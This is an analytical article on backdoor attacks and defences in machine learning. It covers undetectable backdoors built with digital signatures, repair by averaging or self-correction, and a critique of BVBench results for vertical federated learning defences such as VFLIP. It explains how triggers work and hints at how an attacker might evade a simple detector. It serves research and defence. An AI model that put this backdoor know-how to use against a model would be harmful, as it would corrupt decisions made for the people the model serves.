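"Efficient" means running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The result for defenders with full access is notable because the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. But it doesn't apply to the deep networks in common use, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

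In both cases, the difference between two models stays hidden. Under the definition of undetectability, the defender doesn't receive a triggered query, but a prediction-time defence acts when one arrives.

Goldwasser and colleagues' construction for backdooring any classifier uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The model has to contain the public key to recognise the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the check from someone who reads the weights, so a defender who found it could run it on every query and flag triggered ones almost perfectly.

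Something similar may be true of the construction with random features, where the trigger reverses the sign of every feature. In one of the two kinds of honest network, the dot product of two inputs' features approximates a similarity measure that is never negative. A triggered input's dot products with the clean examples nearest to the original input should therefore be clearly negative, and a defender with reference data could check for that. The theorem doesn't rule out this test, because the test requires a triggered input.

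Triggered queries can still be hard to spot. A customer of a hosted model can't read the public key, and a few changed digits in a loan amount look like any other digits. The proof doesn't establish whether triggered queries are easy or hard to spot in general.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

A defender can also skip detection and treat every query as if it carried a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one such repair, in which the defender adds random noise to the query several times and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes, the noisy copies of the clean and triggered inputs are nearly the same, so the model's average answers to them must be too.

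For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a trigger that moves the input by a distance $n$, and a model whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the two averages differ by at most

$$2\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{n}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $n = 0.1\sigma$, this is 0.08, too little to change any but the closest decisions. With $n = 3\sigma$, it is 1.73, and the guarantee is almost worthless. The bound holds for any model, however malicious, and needs no knowledge of the trigger apart from its size.

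An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use a larger change, and a defender who responds with more noise loses accuracy on clean queries. The guarantee also ensures only that similar inputs get similar answers, not that the answers are right. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker can make the model wrong about a chosen input and everything near it. If the loan classifier had a secret blacklist, averaging over small variations of a blacklisted person's application would return the same rejection.

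### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Their alternative is to ask the model about random inputs that may be nowhere near the query. The idea comes from work in the 1980s and 1990s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo some large $n$, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

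$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

The $u$ cancels, so the result is $x+y$ if all three calls are correct, which happens about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is right about 99% of the time after 101 repetitions. The user doesn't need to know where the errors are, and an attacker who has corrupted the answer to $x+y$ gains almost nothing, because the procedure rarely queries $x+y$ directly.

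Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of the input. To answer a query, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, runs the model on both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to estimate the output at the query. Each point is uniformly random over all possible inputs, so a model that is accurate on average will usually be accurate at that point. Repeating the procedure and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad outputs.

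Extrapolating this way can amplify the model's errors. Suppose the query is at position 0 on the line and the random points are at 0.9 and 1, where the model answers $a$ and $b$. The straight line gives $10a - 9b$ at the query, so errors of 0.01 in the model's answers can become an error of 0.19. The problem is worse with many features, because random points then tend to lie far from the query. For an answer accurate to within $\delta$ with $n$ features, the basic theorem requires the model to be accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. With 100 features and $\delta = 1$, that is 0.0005. A refined version reduces the amplification when the noise in the true labels is harmless.

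In return, the defender needs no labelled data or access to the weights, and the number of queries to the model doesn't depend on the number of features. The guarantee covers every backdoor, including undetectable ones. This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because the procedure returns essentially the same answer whether or not the model has a backdoor, so it doesn't require detecting one. The defender can also use the procedure to flag triggered queries, since a large gap between the model's answer and the repaired one is suspicious.

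The security depends on assumptions about the data rather than the model. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but must assume that the true labels are nearly linear or have another known structure, such as a polynomial or a shallow decision tree, and that the inputs follow a known distribution, which is uniform in the main theorems. Goldwasser and colleagues note that secure repair of this kind can't work for every distribution.

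No one knows how to infer a photograph's label from the labels of random other photographs. Knowing the labels of two, for example, doesn't help determine whether a third shows a church. A defender therefore has to run the model on altered versions of the photograph itself, and an attacker can corrupt the model's outputs on those versions.

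## Blocking the attack without recovering the right answer

A repair works only if enough clean information survives the attack. Cho and colleagues didn't measure the recovery rate in their original tests of VFLIP, so those tests couldn't show whether enough had survived. Zhao and colleagues measured it in 2026 with BVBench, a benchmark that runs nine attacks and eight defences for vertical federated learning under the same setup.

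Most earlier tests cut photographs into pieces and gave each participant one piece. BVBench uses five datasets whose features divide naturally between participants. *MARS-VFL* (2025), the source of two of the five, points out that such datasets are scarce because companies rarely publish private data.

Zhao and colleagues trained every system for 50 passes with the same optimiser and learning rate. Where a defence had different settings for different datasets, they used its CIFAR-10 settings throughout, reasoning that a real server can't tune a defence for each new task. The table shows VFLIP's results in percent, averaged over the nine attacks and all target classes. Clean accuracy and recovery are both macro-F1 scores, the per-class averages described earlier.

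| Dataset | Participants | Classes | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 16 | 4 | 63.73 → 18.73 | 37.33 → 30.56 | 48.16 → 17.64 |
| KUHAR | 2 | 18 | 62.81 → 0.31 | 20.48 → 6.18 | 27.20 → 0.32 |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 5 | 41.86 → 5.12 | 49.48 → 24.44 | 27.80 → 6.75 |
| Vehicle | 2 | 3 | 83.70 → 22.44 | 73.68 → 33.62 | 35.66 → 21.30 |
| NUSWIDE | 5 | 2 | 78.08 → 41.94 | 82.80 → 50.00 | 49.36 → 41.94 |

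On KUHAR, VFLIP stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also made the model useless for legitimate users. On all five datasets, triggered inputs were less likely to get the right answer with VFLIP than with no defence.

### One answer for every query?

With VFLIP, attack success was exactly 50% on NUSWIDE, which has two classes, and close to 33.3% on Vehicle, which has three. Both a perfect repair and a model that gave every query the same answer would produce these figures.

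To see why, suppose the trigger no longer has any effect, so that the model gives label $t$ to a share $p(t \mid c)$ of the inputs from class $c$, whatever the attacker wants. BVBench counts inputs that already belong to the target class. With $C$ classes, the attack success rate averaged over all targets is then

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} p(t \mid c) = \frac{1}{C^2}\sum_c 1 = \frac{1}{C},$$

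because the shares for each class add up to 1. In the insurer's three-class task, a perfect model, a model that guesses at random and a model that always answers "medium" would all score 33.3%. An average near $1/C$ therefore shows only that the trigger has stopped working.

The macro-F1 scores rule out the perfect repair. A constant answer scores zero on every class but one, so its macro-F1 is always below $1/C$. If the class it names makes up a share $s$ of the data, the score is

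$$\frac{2s}{C(1+s)}.$$

All of VFLIP's clean accuracy and recovery figures are below $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. On NUSWIDE, clean and triggered inputs both had a macro-F1 of 41.94%, which is what a model would score if it always named a class containing 72% of the data. A constant answer could also explain the 0.31% on KUHAR, which looks much worse than guessing among 18 classes. A model that always named a class with 2.9% of the data would be right 2.9% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.31%.

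The attack success rates are another clue. If the model gives one constant answer in each test, the attack's success rate is 100% when that answer is the target and 0% otherwise. Assuming one run for each of the $9C$ combinations of nine attacks and $C$ possible targets, the average success rate must then be a whole number divided by $9C$.

| Dataset | $1/C$ | Attack success with VFLIP | Nearest whole number of successful tests |
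|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 25.00% | 30.56% | 11 of 36 = 30.56% |
| KUHAR | 5.56% | 6.18% | 10 of 162 = 6.17% |
| PTB-XL | 20.00% | 24.44% | 11 of 45 = 24.44% |
| Vehicle | 33.33% | 33.62% | 9 of 27 = 33.33% |
| NUSWIDE | 50.00% | 50.00% | 9 of 18 = 50.00% |

Three of the five match to two decimal places, and the other two are close. A match this exact would happen by chance about once in 280 times on Satellite and once in 220 on PTB-XL.

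This reading is an inference from the published averages, and Zhao and colleagues don't draw it. Their results for each target class on Satellite mostly support it. With VFLIP, attack success fell below 10% for three of the four classes but rose above the undefended level for class 2, the most common one. A model that usually answered "class 2" would produce this pattern, whereas a perfect repair would score 25% for every target. However, class 2 was the target in only nine of the 36 tests, so 11 complete successes would put at least one other class at 11% or more, and some of the models on Satellite probably gave more than one answer.

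The same pattern appeared in Cho and colleagues' own tests on a two-class dataset when they trained the autoencoder in only one of its two modes.

### Why the rebuild may have failed

VFLIP lowered clean accuracy on Vehicle from 83.70% to 22.44%, probably because it rebuilds every query, flagged or not. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repairs fail because the anomaly detection behind them is unreliable, but that can't be the main reason on Vehicle, where they found that VFLIP detected triggers well. If it also flagged few clean queries there, false alarms can't explain the drop.

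That rebuild would destroy useful information if the participants' data had little in common. The autoencoder learns to predict each embedding while that embedding is hidden. If the other participants' data reveal nothing about it, the best prediction is the same average embedding for everybody. The autoencoder then does not learn to copy an embedding even when it is in its input, so the top model receives the same average embeddings for every person and always gives the same answer. VFLIP would replace the honest participants' embeddings even if they contained all the evidence the model needed.

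There is some evidence that real participants' data are less closely related than the usual test data. Wu, Hou and He (2024), in *VERTIBENCH*, found weak correlations between participants in NUS-WIDE and Vehicle, and strong ones when researchers divide features equally between artificial participants. Their measure starts from the matrix of correlations between the features of participants $i$ and $j$. If $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_d$ are its singular values, then

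$$\text{Pcor}(X_i, X_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\operatorname{sd}(\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_d),$$

where $\operatorname{sd}$ is the standard deviation. They subtract $\text{Pcor}(X_i, X_i)$, the same quantity within one participant, and average over all pairs.

This measures how concentrated the correlations are, which isn't quite the same as redundancy. Suppose the wearable maker and the clinic hold the same two independent measurements. The singular values are 1 and 1, so their standard deviation is 0. If the clinic instead held two completely unrelated measurements, the singular values would be 0 and 0, and the standard deviation would still be 0. The score within each participant is also 0, so subtracting it changes nothing, and the result is the same for perfect redundancy as for none. Real features are seldom independent, so the finding is still useful, but it doesn't establish how well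 an autoencoder could predict one participant's embedding from another's.

The training settings may also explain the failures. Cho and colleagues trained the autoencoder for 20 passes on CIFAR-10. With four participants, the "1 to 1" mode has 12 ordered pairs to learn, so 50,000 training images give each pair about 83,000 training examples over the 20 passes. Satellite has 240 ordered pairs and only 3,927 examples in total, so each pair gets at most about 330, which could easily be too few for the autoencoder to learn anything useful. But each pair in NUSWIDE gets up to 270,000, more than on CIFAR-10, and VFLIP failed there too. Too little training can't explain the failure on NUSWIDE, but an unsuitable learning rate could.

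VFLIP's published vote rule also can't flag anyone when there are only two participants, as on KUHAR and Vehicle. Zhao and colleagues describe no change to the rule, yet they report good detection on Vehicle. They may have counted a query as detected whenever a prediction error exceeded its threshold, whether or not VFLIP then removed an embedding. Or they may have lowered the requirement to one vote. Requiring only one vote would detect triggers but ruin the repair, because a mismatch between two participants usually produces a vote against each of them. VFLIP would then delete both embeddings and have nothing left to rebuild them from, so it would give the same result for every flagged query.

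None of these explanations has been tested separately. A simple experiment would leave unflagged queries unchanged and replace only the embeddings that VFLIP flags. If clean accuracy on NUSWIDE returned to nearly 78%, the drop would be due to rebuilding honest embeddings.

### Better results from other defences

VFLMonitor, which compares the classes that participants' embeddings suggest, did much better than VFLIP. So did several generic defences. Two of these prune or add noise to the gradients that the server returns during training, and two others normalise the embeddings or drop some of them. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, attack success and recovery rate, in percent.

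| Dataset | No defence | VFLMonitor | Gradient noise | Embedding normalisation | Embedding dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 63.7 / 37.3 / 48.2 | 56.2 / 30.7 / 49.8 | 41.0 / 33.6 / 32.4 | 54.7 / 32.9 / 44.9 | 68.1 / 35.8 / 49.1 |
| KUHAR | 62.8 / 20.5 / 27.2 | 26.2 / 7.1 / 16.2 | 40.9 / 15.7 / 22.2 | 57.5 / 13.6 / 37.2 | 27.0 / 17.2 / 17.9 |
| PTB-XL | 41.9 / 49.5 / 27.8 | 25.4 / 25.5 / 18.6 | 14.2 / 24.4 / 13.5 | 42.6 / 48.2 / 29.9 | 47.0 / 44.8 / 34.6 |
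| Vehicle | 83.7 / 73.7 / 35.7 | 62.5 / 29.0 / 31.8 | 82.7 / 57.2 / 53.7 | 84.7 / 73.8 / 42.5 | 84.6 / 75.4 / 42.0 |
| NUSWIDE | 78.1 / 82.8 / 49.4 | 76.7 / 60.1 / 73.2 | 75.9 / 54.4 / 71.6 | 76.7 / 54.0 / 68.3 | 78.7 / 78.4 / 54.8 |

On Vehicle, VFLMonitor blocked most attacks without restoring the right answers. Its attack success rate of 29.0% is too low, since a perfect repair would score 33.3%, so it must have given other labels to some inputs whose correct label was the target. The detector from Yuan and colleagues lost at most about four points of clean accuracy and halved attack success on Vehicle. But recovery fell slightly on all five datasets, which makes sense because the method detects triggers without repairing them.

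On NUSWIDE, VFLMonitor raised recovery from 49.4% to 73.2%, within 3.5 points of its clean accuracy, so Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that no defence restores correct predictions is too sweeping for that dataset. Gradient noise and embedding normalisation also did well there, with attack success rates of about 54%, close to the 50% that a perfect repair would give. Generic defences had the highest recovery rates on KUHAR, PTB-XL and Vehicle, although Zhao and colleagues see a clear advantage for defences designed for vertical federated learning.

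The NUSWIDE result suggests that enough clean information survived there, even though VFLIP couldn't use it. Getting the insurance decision right is often much easier than predicting the wearable maker's embedding, because the other suppliers' data only has to indicate the risk, not resemble the embedding. A clinic record of heart failure may reveal little about how many steps someone takes, but it is probably enough to predict "high risk".

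How much recovery was possible on the other datasets is unclear. Zhao and colleagues expect recovery to approach clean accuracy, but clean accuracy benefits from the attacker's honest data. If the attacker has overwritten those data, the fairer target is the accuracy of a top model trained only on the honest participants' embeddings, which they don't report. The attacker leaves 15 honest embeddings untouched on Satellite, where it controls one-sixteenth of the top model's input, but only one on Vehicle.

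### How far to trust the benchmark

BVBench also produced surprisingly weak attacks. VILLAIN, which adds a pattern to the attacker's embedding, succeeded 9.99% of the time on CIFAR-10, almost exactly the rate expected from a trigger with no effect in a ten-class task. *FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026), which proposes a training-time defence, reports a 90.99% success rate for VILLAIN in a similar system.

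| Tests of VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 | Participants | Bottom model | Optimiser | Training passes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, attacker knows the labels | 4 | VGG19 | SGD | 50 | 99.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | 2 | ResNet-18 | Adam, rate 0.001 | 100 | 91.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 | ResNet-18 | Adam, rate 0.001 | 50 | 10.0% |

The gap between the last two rows may be due more to the attacker's knowledge than to Hu and colleagues' deeper top model and longer training. They assumed that the attacker had enough true labels to plant the backdoor, while VILLAIN normally starts from one labelled example and infers the rest. The bottom model and optimiser can't explain the gap, but a faulty implementation could also contribute. In BVBench, VILLAIN lowered clean accuracy on KUHAR from 62.9% to 12.4%, a drop that a sensible attacker would avoid because the server would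 notice it.

The results also agree unevenly for other attacks. BackSplitVFL, which replaces embeddings with a trigger, succeeded 94% of the time in the *FILTER* tests and 88% in BVBench. For Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL, the figures were about 72% and 15%. Zhao and colleagues say they contacted the original researchers when they couldn't reproduce a result. Their point that small changes in configuration matter is well supported, but it applies equally to their own configuration.

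It also makes the defence results harder to interpret. On KUHAR, six of the nine attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time without any defence, so the average of 20.48% came mostly from the other three. One attack, BAEVFL, went from 100% success to zero within two training passes on Vehicle and was back at 100% two passes later. A defence tested during that drop could appear to block an attack that had failed by itself. BackSplitVFL was more reliable, succeeding at least 72% of the time on every dataset. This weakens the researchers' claim that no attack is consistently strong, though BackSplitVFL needs several labelled examples of the target class.

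The most useful missing result for VFLIP is the one on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues included that dataset to check their reimplementations but left it out of their main comparison of defences. A clean accuracy near the original 75% would have shown that their version of VFLIP worked and that the realistic datasets caused the collapse.

Using untuned settings is fair for the parts of a defence that can't be tuned without examples of an attack, such as VFLMonitor's number of likely classes. It is less fair for clean accuracy, because the insurer has labels for its training data and would quickly notice that its accuracy had fallen from 84% to 22%. It could then train the autoencoder differently or switch VFLIP off. The benchmark therefore gives strong evidence that VFLIP's published settings don't transfer, but much weaker evidence that no settings would work.

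### Does VFLIP need clean reference data?

Zhao and colleagues also reject all the existing defences for vertical federated learning on principle, because they think each one needs clean reference embeddings.

This is plainly true of *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*, which requires a clean validation set equal to 5% of the data. For each class, the server divides the correctly classified training embeddings into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect. It estimates the trigger as

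$$\hat{\delta} = \text{mean of the suspect cluster} - \text{mean of the clean validation embeddings}.$$

It then adds $\hat{\delta}$ to validation examples from other classes. The server assumes that the class whose estimated trigger causes the most misclassifications is the attacker's target, and fine-tunes the top model to resist that trigger.

Every operator needs validation data anyway, which is the usual defence of this requirement, but labels are easier to check than embeddings, and the attacker supplies part of every validation embedding. If the attacker adds its trigger $\delta$ to a share $q$ of the target-class validation examples, their mean shifts by $q\delta$, so the server's estimate of the trigger shrinks from $\delta$ to $(1-q)\delta$.

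VFLIP's autoencoder learns from poisoned embeddings. The defence remained stable when Cho and colleagues raised the attacker's poisoning budget from 10% to 90%. So, at least in their tests, VFLIP didn't need clean embeddings as long as the trigger appeared mainly with the target class.

The server can't verify that condition, so Zhao and colleagues are right that VFLIP makes an assumption about its reference data, but they are wrong to describe it as a need for clean data. Poisoned reference data also doesn't easily explain the collapse in clean accuracy, because VFLIP learned from poisoned embeddings in the original tests too and lost only a few points.

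### Effective triggers are easy to spot

The other assumption behind repair, that a trigger leaves an irregularity, fared much better in BVBench. Zhao and colleagues scored each embedding using only its largest coordinate in absolute value, $r(x)$. If $F$ gives the share of that participant's training embeddings with a value no larger than this, the score is

$$S(x) = \min\left(1,\; 2\left(1-F(r(x))\right)\right).$$

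Low scores are suspicious. An embedding at or below the median scores 1, and one larger than 99% of the training embeddings scores 0.02.

This simple score separated triggered from clean embeddings with an AUROC close to 1 when an attack was highly successful, but only about 0.6 to 0.7 when it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Comparing each embedding with others of the same class made little difference, so the server doesn't need to know a query's label. Even BackSplitVFL, which keeps its trigger within the largest values seen in clean embeddings, was easy to detect, because hardly any clean embeddings come near those values.

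Even a detector with a good AUROC needs a suitable threshold, which is harder to choose if the training embeddings contain triggers. Suppose the insurer has three equally common classes and the attacker triggered half the low-risk people during training. One-sixth of the stored embeddings then carry the trigger. If every triggered embedding has a larger maximum coordinate than any clean one, the AUROC is 1. But if the insurer flags only queries above the 99th percentile of the stored values, it catches about 6% of triggered queries, because triggered embeddings make up the top sixth of those values.

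The attacks also weren't designed to avoid this score. An attacker could spread the trigger over many coordinates to limit the largest one, but whether the attack would still work is an open question. For existing attacks, though, finding the trigger seems much easier than working out what the embedding should have been.

### Several attackers

On NUSWIDE, two attackers who cooperated on the same target class were more successful than one attacker alone, while attackers with different targets interfered with each other. Most defences left the cooperating attackers' success rates close to the undefended level. In Cho and colleagues' eight-participant tests, by contrast, VFLIP held the success rates of three cooperating attackers to between 2% and 18%.

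When the attackers had different targets, VFLIP could suppress one backdoor while making the other more successful. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as uneven protection, but a model that gave every input the same answer would produce the same pattern. If the insurer's model rated every applicant "low risk", an attacker aiming for "high risk" would never succeed and one aiming for "low risk" would always succeed, even if neither trigger had any effect.
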